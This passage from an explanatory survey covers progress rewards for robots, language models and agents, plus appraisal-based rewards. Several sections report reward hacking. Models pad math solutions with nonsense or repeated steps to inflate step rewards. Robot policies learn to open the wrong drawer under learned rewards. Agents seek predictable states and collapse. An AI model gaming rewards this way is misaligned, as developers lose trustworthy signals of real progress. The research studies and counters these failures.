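| Task state | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Model's score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |

The model misses the drop completely, yet its score has a correlation of 0.99 with time. For a perfect model, whose score equalled the task state at every second, the correlation would be only 0.83.

Liang and colleagues therefore added a test of direction. They compared the score at each second with the score one second later, on the 17,381 steps where the task state changed, and it fell on 1,702 of them. Recall is the share of these falls that a model predicts, and precision is the share of its predicted falls that are real. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are. The model in the cup example has a recall and an F1 of zero, while the perfect model has an F1 of 1.

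### What the scores followed

The study covered 27 evaluators. Nineteen were built for robots, seven were general-purpose models that accept images, and one was a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. The control was a "score" equal to the elapsed time. The table shows the control and some of the evaluators. The general-purpose models received the whole video in order.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
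|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Robo-Dopamine (3B) | 0.324 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.202 |

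The clock had a higher correlation with time than every evaluator, although it can't detect setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 on falls, at about 0.37. About three quarters of the falls it reported were real, but it missed three quarters of those that happened. When given only two neighbouring frames at a time, it caught more falls (36%), but two thirds of its reports were false alarms.

RoboReward grades an attempt from 1 to 5, which is too coarse to capture most one-second changes, and its score stayed the same on 73% of the steps. Many of the other robot models had scores that changed in the wrong direction. The median model's score fell on a quarter of the steps where the task was advancing.

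General-purpose models' progress scores fell much more often after drops and failed releases than they did overall, but barely more often than usual after placements at the wrong destination. In a video where the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress. Robometer did better on wrong placements, but no robot model detected more than half of them.

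Part of the low recall may come from the labels. About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, such as a missed grasp. The labelling program gives some credit during an attempt and takes it back if the attempt fails. A model that gave no credit for a grasp that was going to fail would have none to take back, and the test would count that as a miss. But this can't explain all of the low recall, because the general-purpose models that saw whole videos also missed at least 61% of the falls after drops and failed releases. The direction test also leaves out steps on which the task state stays the same, so it provides little evidence about stalls.

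Another comparison used the 131 attempts that had a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more closely with elapsed time than with task state in most of these attempts. The typical gap between the two correlations was at most 0.05, so the tendency to follow elapsed time was consistent but weak.

Hiding the decisive view also made 24 of 26 evaluators worse at judging direction. In 22 videos the camera showed nothing relevant, but six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress on at least 55% of the steps when they compared pairs of frames. Some of this was unavoidable because the prompt made them choose between "closer" and "further". When they scored whole videos and could repeat a number, their scores stayed nearly constant.

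Final scores were much more reliable. Across 28 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the task's most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random pick. When each model's final scores were used to select the top tenth of all attempts, all of Robometer's selections were fully complete, as were 93% of RoboReward's and 47% of a random selection. RoboReward was one of the best filters even though it was the worst robot model at detecting setbacks. A filter only has to rank finished attempts above unfinished ones, which doesn't require detecting when each attempt went wrong.

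### Training a robot on the score

Using a progress score to choose among recorded attempts can do only limited harm, because at worst it picks a bad attempt that already exists. A robot in training produces new attempts, and the ones the score overrates become more common. Liang and colleagues argue that a score therefore needs to be more accurate as optimization pressure increases, meaning how hard a procedure searches for behaviour that scores well.

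In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens under that pressure. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and failed to open the middle one.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. It opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the wrong one in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 attempts with PPO and a frozen reward model. In the main runs, the reward was Robometer's end-of-attempt estimate of the probability that the robot had succeeded. Other runs used RoboReward's grade or the reward that Robometer's developers recommend, which includes its progress estimate. Control runs rewarded the policy for how far the middle drawer had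 actually opened.

| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, recommended reward with progress | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three learned rewards raised the robot's success rate but also made it more likely to open the wrong drawer, so training would have seemed to be going well if judged by the success rate alone.

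Robometer's recommended reward resembles the level reward minus 1, which worked in the corridor. The reward at each step is the estimated progress minus 1, and rewards stop once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In recordings from a related experiment, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also passed it about 60 steps earlier on average, out of 300. Opening the wrong drawer was therefore a quicker way to end the negative rewards than opening the right one.

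Policies trained on Robometer also opened the wrong drawer more often on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, they did so 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the true opening. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, but the 95% interval for that increase includes zero.

### Why the mistake spreads

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. That fell to 54%, close to chance, when the failures included only wrong-drawer attempts. Most failed attempts made little progress with any drawer, so they were easy to recognize and raised the overall figure.

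Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task in the instruction but not which drawer it named. Luo and colleagues tested it on videos of a robot opening the middle drawer. Changing the instruction to opening the top drawer raised the average score from 0.68 to 0.75, while changing it to picking up a cup lowered the score to 0.01.

To explain how training spreads the error, the researchers use a standard result about methods that maximize a score while penalizing departures from the starting policy. The best policy under such a penalty gives each possible attempt its probability under the starting policy times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure.

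A rough calculation shows what this does to the drawer task. Give every attempt the average score of its group, and set β to 0.5. (The figure of 0.18 for other failures follows from the overall average of 0.32.)

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | e^(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 1.43 | 47% |

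Successes and wrong-drawer failures both score far above average, so both become more common and the other failures become less common. This happens even if Robometer doesn't score wrong-drawer failures higher than successes.

When training optimizes the score more strongly, the outcome depends on the very highest scores. Luo and colleagues had a second starting policy whose wrong-drawer failures scored higher on average (0.70) than its successes (0.63). In one experiment, training could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of the random noise from which this policy generates its movements, so it could settle on whichever patterns scored best. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. The same method reached 54 successes when the reward was how far the drawer actually opened.

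### How accurate is accurate enough?

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that an imperfect score can be useful. They trained reward models on three simulated tasks and used these models to improve robot policies. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, and clearly better than those trained on a learned judgment of success or failure. More accurate reward models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On real robots, training with RoboReward beat training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, but rewards given by people worked better than either.

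These results don't contradict CriticHack, in which RoboReward also raised the success rate. Lee and colleagues measured success rates, which don't show whether the remaining failures have become more harmful. Whether six more successes per hundred attempts are worth twelve more wrong-drawer failures depends on how harmful those failures are, given what the drawer contains.

In a second CriticHack task, training with the same reward model helped or hurt performance depending on where the objects were. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy largely chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one position. Training eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success to 88% when the red cube was in that position, but wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% when a similar-looking decoy was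 there instead. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results before training from the scores of the starting policy's attempts.

The argument from optimization pressure is weaker when the learned score Φ is used for potential-based shaping alongside a correct task reward, as in Event2Reward, because an error in Φ can't make opening the wrong drawer the best policy. In CriticHack, the learned score was the robots' whole reward, so an error in it could change which policy was best.

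### Finding and fixing the errors

Designers can also use the prediction method as a check before training. They run the starting policy once, label 120 to 512 attempts and compare average scores. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. This prediction was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. Someone has to think of the failure in advance, because the labeller needs to know what to look for.

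In a simulator, the researchers could also correct the reward. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting place, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer, so moving the wrong object earned no reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done so much harm, the policy stopped stacking the wrong cube and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, made results on the drawer task worse. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successes, so the rule took away the reward for those too.

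Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models need far more recordings of robots failing, behaving dangerously or doing a task badly. They compared three models' rankings of real robot attempts with people's rankings. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for tasks that involved tools. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from ranking attempts by the sum of their frame scores, which can favour longer attempts.

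In two examples, the models' scores did not reflect the robot's mistakes. One robot was told to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave it high scores. Another robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and scores from two of the models kept rising.

Tian and colleagues then gave one of the models, GPT-5 with a scoring prompt, examples of failure. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved its agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. Agreement improved by about 10% on pouring and tool use, but only when the examples also showed how the score should change at each moment.

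Collecting failures is slow and sometimes dangerous, so one objection is that a model could instead report when it is unsure. Tian and colleagues reply that designers cannot measure how often a model trained only on successes approves of failures. Another objection is that cameras miss forces and touch, but the people who ranked the attempts could judge the attempts without those signals. The researchers are more open to explicit rules, such as a penalty for touching the bowl, which they expect to complement learned scores.

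Training on failure data alone may not be enough to make scores follow the task. VLAC-Cut learned from recordings with failures and recoveries, and it had the best F1 on falls among robot models with a single camera view. But it caught only 15% of the falls in which a robot lost something it had already achieved, though these falls came from just seven attempts. In the suites on ineffective motions and broken constraints, it also gave half of the failed attempts a final score typical of success. Liang and colleagues suggest labelling failures by cause, so that a model learns to recognize a wrong destination as well as a drop.

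## Progress rewards for language models

Progress models for robots rely on time labels or human annotation because it is hard to restart a physical task repeatedly from the same intermediate state, such as a half-folded shirt. A language model, however, can easily finish a half-written solution to a mathematics problem twenty times from the same point, and a program can check the answers. If 5 of the 20 are correct, the unfinished solution has an estimated 0.25 chance of success, and the next step makes progress if it raises that estimate.

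Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, turned this idea into a reward. They treat each line of a solution as a step, so the state is the problem plus everything written so far. They call the model in training the base policy and the model that finishes the partial solutions the prover, written μ. V^μ(s) is the probability that the prover reaches the correct answer from state s, and the reward for a step is

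V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s)

This is a difference reward with V^μ as the progress measure. A made-up solution shows how it works:

| Step | Prover's chance of success afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (Problem alone) | 0.25 | – |
| Restate the problem | 0.25 | 0 |
| Choose a useful substitution | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| Make a slip in the algebra | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Fix the slip and give the right answer | 1.00 | +0.60 |

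Most earlier process reward models, which score a solution step by step, judged whether each step was correct and relevant. Setlur and colleagues argue against scoring steps this way, because restating the problem is correct but gets the model no closer to the answer, while a clumsy or even mistaken step may help it find an approach that works.

### Choosing the prover

Using the base policy as the prover means measuring progress by its own success rate. Training on final answers already favours the steps from which the base policy succeeds more often, so this progress reward only makes the same update larger.

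A very weak prover fails from almost every state, so V^μ stays near 0 and each step earns almost no reward. A very strong prover can recover from a useless or mistaken step, so V^μ stays near 1 and each step again earns almost no reward.

One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to give the base policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If the base policy succeeds with probability q, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose that the base policy succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 15% of the time after another:

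| K | After the worse step | After the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The gap between the success rates after the two steps nearly triples with four attempts but almost disappears with a hundred. The best number of attempts, K, depends on how hard the problem is. On an easier problem, where the base policy succeeds 60% of the time after one step and 80% after the other, four attempts shrink the gap from 0.20 to 0.02.

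Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one small update improves the base policy, assuming exact values. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's progress rewards across the steps the base policy might write. It falls if those rewards tend to be higher for steps from which the base policy does worse. A prover can meet both conditions without being better at math than the base policy, so a weak model can help to train a stronger one.

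In a toy task, a small network had to write a ten-token sequence that contained a hidden five-token pattern. Training with progress rewards was about ten times as sample-efficient as rewarding only the complete pattern, but only with provers of intermediate strength.

### Gains in search and training

To avoid sampling completions at every step, Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict the prover's success rate. They first used it for beam search, which builds several solutions in parallel and keeps only the highest-scoring partial ones. If the score is only the chance of success, a bad step from a promising partial solution can outscore a good step from a weak one. In their illustration, the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raises it by 0.20. They therefore added a weighted term for the prover's progress to the score.

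On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, this search was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking the one a trained scorer rated highest. It also used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. The best-of-4 prover beat both the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as the base policy, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion one.

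Progress rewards also helped in reinforcement learning, where earlier step rewards with automatic labels had improved accuracy by only 1–2%. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards to the reward for a correct answer raised accuracy by over 7% compared with the answer reward alone and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. The trained models also solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both models, although both soon outperformed it.

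The efficiency figure counts only the reinforcement learning. The progress model needed its own training data, with 20 completions for each of more than 300,000 partial solutions. A developer who uses the progress model for only one training run may save much less than that figure.

### Adding up the rewards

Text generation has two properties that simplify the theory of shaping. Adding a line to a text leads to exactly one new state, and developers usually don't discount. The step rewards of a whole solution therefore cancel except at the two ends:

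V^μ(finished solution) − V^μ(problem)

The prover has nothing left to write once the solution is finished, so the first term is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Call this task reward R, and let α be the weight on the progress rewards. The total is

R + α[R − V^μ(problem)] = (1 + α)R − αV^μ(problem)

The last term is the same for every solution to the problem, so the best policy is still the one that gives the correct answer most often. In the example above, the progress rewards add up to 0.75 for any correct solution and −0.25 for any wrong one, regardless of length.

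The final Φ doesn't have to be zero here, because it equals the task reward and so only counts that reward twice. A trained progress model could break this equality by scoring a wrong final answer above zero, so it is safer to take the last value from the answer key.

This argument assumes that each step gets credit for all the rewards that come after it. The update that Setlur and colleagues derive doesn't work that way. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, write out a version for training on groups of solutions to the same problem. The credit for step i is

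(R − R̄) + α[V^μ(sᵢ₊₁) − V^μ(sᵢ)]

where R̄ is the average task reward in the group. The first part depends on the whole solution, but the second contains only the progress made in step i. Later losses no longer cancel earlier gains. For the progress term, it is as if the discount factor were 0.

Suppose a problem can be solved by a clever substitution or by working through many cases. The model being trained has become good at substitution, but the prover is bad at it. The prover picks each approach half the time, so its chance of success at the outset is 0.25. This example sets α to 3, the weight Setlur and colleagues used for their larger model, and omits R̄, which affects both approaches equally.

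| First step | Model's success rate | Prover's success rate | Credit with all later progress | Credit with this step's progress only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.85 | 0.45 |
| Many cases | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.65 | 1.05 |

Substitution correctly gets more credit than working through cases when the reward includes all later progress. If the reward counts only the first step's progress, the model learns to work through cases and solves fewer problems. The lower bound on improvement penalizes this misalignment.

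Restoring the missing credit would remove both the distortion and the benefit. A step written in state s would then have an expected credit of (1 + α) times the model's chance of success, minus αV^μ(s). The subtracted term is the same for every step the model could write there, so it can't change which step the update favours. On average, the update would be 1 + α times the update from final answers alone, and the prover could affect only the amount of random noise. A progress reward of this kind can therefore give the model new guidance only if it isn't policy-invariant.

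### A task the model never solves

Progress rewards should be most useful when a model never reaches the right answer. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this with a puzzle in which the model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, never solved it.

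A best-of-4 prover made from the same model never managed it either. V^μ was 0 everywhere, so every progress reward was 0 too.

Prakash and Buvanesh then made provers from two models they had trained with the help of smaller graphs. These models solved about 65% and 85% of the large graphs. About half of the steps now earned a nonzero progress reward with the first prover, and about 60% with the second, but the model in training still solved no graphs. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect the provers were too poorly aligned with the model in training.

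The provers may also have been too strong. Each was a best-of-4 version of its base model. If a base model solved every graph with probability 0.65, its best-of-4 version would succeed 98.5% of the time, so a good first step could raise that rate only slightly and would earn little reward. The actual gap between good and bad steps depends on how success varied across graphs and partial answers.

The model learned to solve the large graphs from the final-answer reward alone when training included an equal share of easier graphs, which had five branches of five nodes. Adding only graphs with two branches, or only graphs with branches two nodes long, didn't help because the model learned shortcuts that fail on large graphs. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so a developer wouldn't need to know in advance which difficulty was right.

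Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one puzzle, and they had to write their own implementation of the progress reward. Their result is consistent with the gains on MATH, where the models could already solve some of the problems. Progress rewards and the final-answer reward alone both worked on star graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

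### Paying for correct steps

Scoring the correctness of each step is more common than measuring progress, but it encourages models to add unnecessary steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with a reward for a correct final answer plus a score for each step, based on an estimate of whether the solution was correct so far. The model was less accurate than one trained on final answers alone.

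The model's solutions had grown longer and contained far more steps, many of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the model was asked to find the tenth term of a sequence and wrote short lines announcing a plan, such as "Understand pattern". The first few lines received scores between 0.93 and 0.98, and the solution's total reward was about 146. Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding nonsense lines to correct solutions or repeating a line from the middle. Both changes raised the total reward.

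As with the level reward in the corridor, the model earns more by putting off the end.

Setlur and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used V^μ(s′) as the reward instead of the change in V^μ. The model learned to begin every solution by rephrasing the problem, and never stopped. V^μ(s′) is positive whenever the prover has any chance of success, so the model earned a reward for a step that achieved nothing. In theory, subtracting V^μ(s) shouldn't matter, since it lowers the reward of every possible next step equally. But training uses only the few steps that the model writes, and a positive reward makes those more likely whether or not they help.

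Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs:

- **Clipping:** They subtract a threshold η from each score and replace any positive result with zero, so the reward is min(score − η, 0). With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and one that scores 0.20 earns −0.70. Padding then earns nothing at best.
- **Differencing:** They use the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps and drop the reward for the last step, where the final answer provides the feedback. Repeating a step then doesn't increase the total.

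Both methods made training stable across several scorers and models. With a carefully chosen reward, training improved every model tested, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was already very good at these problems. Clipping gives a model some reason to write fewer steps, since each step can only lower its reward, but the reward for a correct answer counteracts this incentive.

### The worst step

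Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the problem to adding up step scores. People who use step scores to choose among finished solutions usually judge a solution by its lowest score, because one wrong step can ruin it. Reinforcement learning adds the scores, so several good steps can outweigh one that ruins the solution. The paper's method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score in the solution as its return, and the steps after it get 0.

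Suppose a solution has two sensible opening steps, then an error, then a step that follows correctly from the error:

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Recall a formula | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Apply it wrongly | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Continue from the error | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

When the reward is the sum of the scores for each step in a solution, a model learns to do more planning even if the solution fails. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to think about a problem without solving it, and training collapsed almost immediately. When they used the lowest step score instead, training on step scores matched the performance of training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps.

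Using the minimum, however, favours short solutions, because a solution's lowest score can only fall or stay the same as the solution gets longer. Cheng and colleagues saw models that wrote only one step or none, and they changed how they calculated the average that each return is compared with, partly to prevent this. Their best model, which was also rewarded for correct final answers on 10% of the training problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

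Some long, highly repetitive solutions still ended in an answer that the checking program accepted, and training on them could make a model collapse within five updates. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition, too few steps, and correct answers reached by faulty logic among the common forms of reward hacking.

### A checklist for agents

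Measuring progress by sampling completions takes much longer when a model acts as an agent. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) trained models on computing tasks such as repairing a company's sales database. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model they used to time the tasks, takes a median of 12.4 minutes per attempt, so finishing a task twenty times from every intermediate point would be impractical.

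One approach measures progress with a checklist, without a trained progress model or human labels. For each task, a program generates the correct data and then damages the files in known ways. The agent gets only the damaged files and a description of the job. Because the correct data is known for every stage of the repair, another program can grade the agent's files after each turn.

Each item v on the checklist has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. The progress measure is

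Φ(s) = Σ w_v c̃_v(s)

where c̃_v is the lowest score among the item and all its prerequisites. For example, suppose the table of sales has a weight of 0.4, the table of products 0.2 and the links between them 0.4. The sales table is half right, and the other two items look perfect. Since the links depend on both tables, they get a score of only 0.5, and Φ is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. Without the rule about prerequisites it would be 0.8, and an agent could earn credit for linking tables full of errors.

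Hu and colleagues include a task in their collection of 1,170 only if it passes several automatic checks. Fourteen attempts to cheat the grader, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, must score 0. Φ must rise to 1 along a correct solution and fall when the agent destroys finished work. Two independently written programs must solve the task and produce identical files. The progress grader shares no code with the program that decides whether the agent has passed, so a bug in one doesn't automatically affect the other.

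These checks cover only the failures that the designers thought of, but they go well beyond what most robot progress models offer because the correct files exist before the agent starts.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO and similar methods compare several attempts at the same task, and they learn nothing when all of them get the same reward. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 92%. Hu and colleagues therefore reward an attempt with

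R + 0.25 Φ(s_T)

where R is 1 if the agent passes and s_T is the final state of its files. They graded 192 attempts at the database task in 24 groups, and none passed. The task reward was 0 throughout, but Φ varied within every group. One agent had even repaired the whole database and then run out of space before submitting it.

The progress rewards that produce this total are undiscounted differences in Φ, and each turn gets credit for all the progress after it. Setting Φ to zero at the end, as policy invariance requires, would give every failed attempt the same total again, so Hu and colleagues keep the final Φ and acknowledge that this changes the objective.

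A successful attempt always earns a reward of 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so an agent never gains by giving up a certain pass for partial credit. But a policy that succeeds less often can still have a higher average reward. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and gets 90% of the way to the goal when it fails, while another passes 20% of the time but gets only 10% of the way when it fails. The first averages 0.33 and the second 0.27, so training favors the first even though it succeeds half as often. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only if the two success rates are less than 20 percentage points apart. That is a wide margin on tasks where the untrained 27-billion-parameter model passes about 3% of the time.

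A small weight on the extra reward isn't always a safeguard either. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping website. The agents had to predict what they would see after each action, and received an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy. This reward has the same difference form as a task-progress reward, though it doesn't measure task progress, and it can add at most 0.1 to an episode's total reward.

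All eleven runs that kept this reward under standard GRPO collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up in situations they could predict perfectly, and their success rate fell to about zero.

This happens because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If four failed attempts get extra rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, these become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making the extra rewards ten times smaller gives the same four numbers. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the agents ended with success rates of 1% or less each time.

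The software also compared individual steps, each with its own reward, so the cancelling of gains and losses over an episode didn't help. When Wang removed only the division by the spread, the agents did about as well as agents without the extra reward. No version that used predictions as a reward measurably improved on ordinary training in either environment.

Hu and colleagues cite this collapse and argue that their own reward is safe because Φ measures real progress on the task. When every attempt in a group fails, Φ is effectively the whole objective, so their safeguards against gaming matter more than one would expect from its weight of 0.25.

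### What the checklist added

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts at each. Training raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B solved at least once from three (17%) to five (28%), the same as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, its success rate per attempt rose from 4% to 10%.

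Those gains come from the new training tasks and the progress reward together. To separate their effects, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same tasks with different rewards. The average score in the table includes partial credit from the benchmark's own graders.

| Reward | Average score | Tasks solved at least once (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 1 |
| Passing only | 0.25 | 1 |
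| Passing, plus Φ at every turn | 0.29 | 1 |
| Passing, plus changes in Φ | 0.29 | 2 |

Rewarding only passing did not measurably improve the model, while both progress rewards raised its average score. The level reward matched the difference reward on average score, but with it more attempts ran out of space before the agent submitted anything. The level reward credited each turn only with the current Φ, so a turn that prepared later progress got no credit for it.

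Rewarding changes in Φ also cut the computing time per training step to 9.0 GPU-hours, from 16.7 when only a pass was rewarded. The training software discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and generates new ones, and progress rewards make such groups rarer. The gain in solved tasks is harder to trust than this saving because it amounts to one extra task and every run used the same random seed.

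## Rewards computed from appraisals

The checklist for computing tasks measured only how much of the job was done. Appraisals, the evaluations thought to produce emotions, cover much more, including who caused an event and how urgent it is, so progress toward the goal is only one part of a reward computed from them.

### Joy and fear as patterns

Klaus Scherer's appraisal theory is one of the most extensive. *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* (Marinier, Laird and Lewis, 2009) lists its 16 dimensions in four groups. Relevance includes whether an event is sudden, pleasant or important to a goal. Implication covers who caused it, what will probably follow and whether it helps. Coping potential covers how far anyone can control the event, how much power the person has over it and how easily the person could adjust to it. Normative significance covers whether the event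 fits the person's own standards and those of others.

An emotion such as joy or fear corresponds to a typical pattern of values:

| Appraisal | Joy | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | Medium or high | High |
| Goal relevance | High | High |
| Outcome probability | Very high | High |
| Discrepancy from expectation | Any | High |
| Conduciveness | Very high | Low |
| Urgency | Low | Very high |
| Power | Any | Very low |

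Conduciveness, the appraisal of whether an event helps or hinders the agent's goals, separates the two most clearly. Conduciveness alone can't identify an emotion, because it is low in both fear and rage. Rage differs from fear mainly in having high power. In Scherer's theory, emotion names label common regions of a continuous space, so many appraisal patterns have no name.

### How the Soar agent produces appraisals

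Marinier and colleagues built their model in Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a program that supplies general-purpose memory, decision-making and learning for many tasks. They combined it with a list of operations that the psychologist Allen Newell thought any agent must perform. They argue that these operations need appraisals as data. An agent can't choose what to attend to, for example, without some estimate of what is relevant. The model uses 11 of Scherer's 16 dimensions, and they arise at different stages:

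| Stage | What the agent does | Appraisals it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Takes in raw input | Suddenness, unpredictability |
| Encode | Describes each stimulus in terms of the task | Goal relevance, intrinsic pleasantness |
| Attend | Picks one stimulus | None |
| Comprehend | Interprets the stimulus and checks it against a prediction | Conduciveness, control, power, who or what caused it and why, discrepancy from expectation |
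| Intend | Chooses an action and predicts the result | Outcome probability |

The agent then acts, and the outcome probability carries over to the next cycle, when the agent finds out whether its prediction was right.

In one example, an agent on a grid has a goal four cells to the east, but a wall blocks the way. Each of the four directions is a stimulus. The agent appraises the wall as unpredictable because it expects few walls, unpleasant because walls only get in the way, and relevant because this one lies on the direct path. The agent chooses a stimulus at random, with extreme appraisals making a stimulus more likely to be chosen, so it will probably attend to the wall. It then appraises conduciveness, control and power as low, and discrepancy as high because it had predicted an open path.

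Every other direction leads away from the goal, so the agent is in the kind of dead end that traps agents rewarded for straight-line distance. It gets out by setting itself the subtask of reaching the next column in any row, so moving north no longer counts as a step back. The agent also compares its current distance to the goal with the shortest distance at which it has started any earlier subtask. If it is now closer, it treats the new subtask as a good one, and conduciveness is higher during that subtask. This comparison resembles the reward for a new best, which also ignores temporary retreats.

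### From appraisals to a feeling

To make one number out of the appraisals, Marinier and colleagues calculate an intensity:

I = [(1 − OP)(1 − DE) + OP × DE] × A

OP is the outcome probability and DE is the discrepancy from expectation. The bracket is a surprise factor. It is high when a confident prediction fails or an unlikely one comes true. A is an average of the other numerical appraisals:

A = (suddenness + unpredictability + goal relevance + |pleasantness|/2 + |conduciveness|/2 + |control|/2 + |power|/2) / 7

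The vertical bars denote absolute values, which are needed because the last four appraisals run from −1 to 1 and both extremes are intense. If some appraisals are missing, the average covers the rest. The paper's worked example averages suddenness, goal relevance and conduciveness values of 1 but leaves out the halving, so it gets 1 instead of the 0.83 that the printed formula would give.

Intensity has no direction, so the sign comes from conduciveness. Suppose A is 0.5 and the agent predicted an open path with an outcome probability of 0.8:

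| What the agent finds | Discrepancy | Surprise factor | Signed intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open path | 0.1 | 0.26 | +0.13 |
| A wall | 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.37 |

The setback is almost three times as intense as the success. If the agent had been certain that the path would be open, and had been right, the intensity would have been 0, however much the path helped. People rarely get excited about what they fully expected, so this is plausible for a feeling. But using intensity as a reward is awkward, because an agent that perfectly predicted its own success would get no reward for it.

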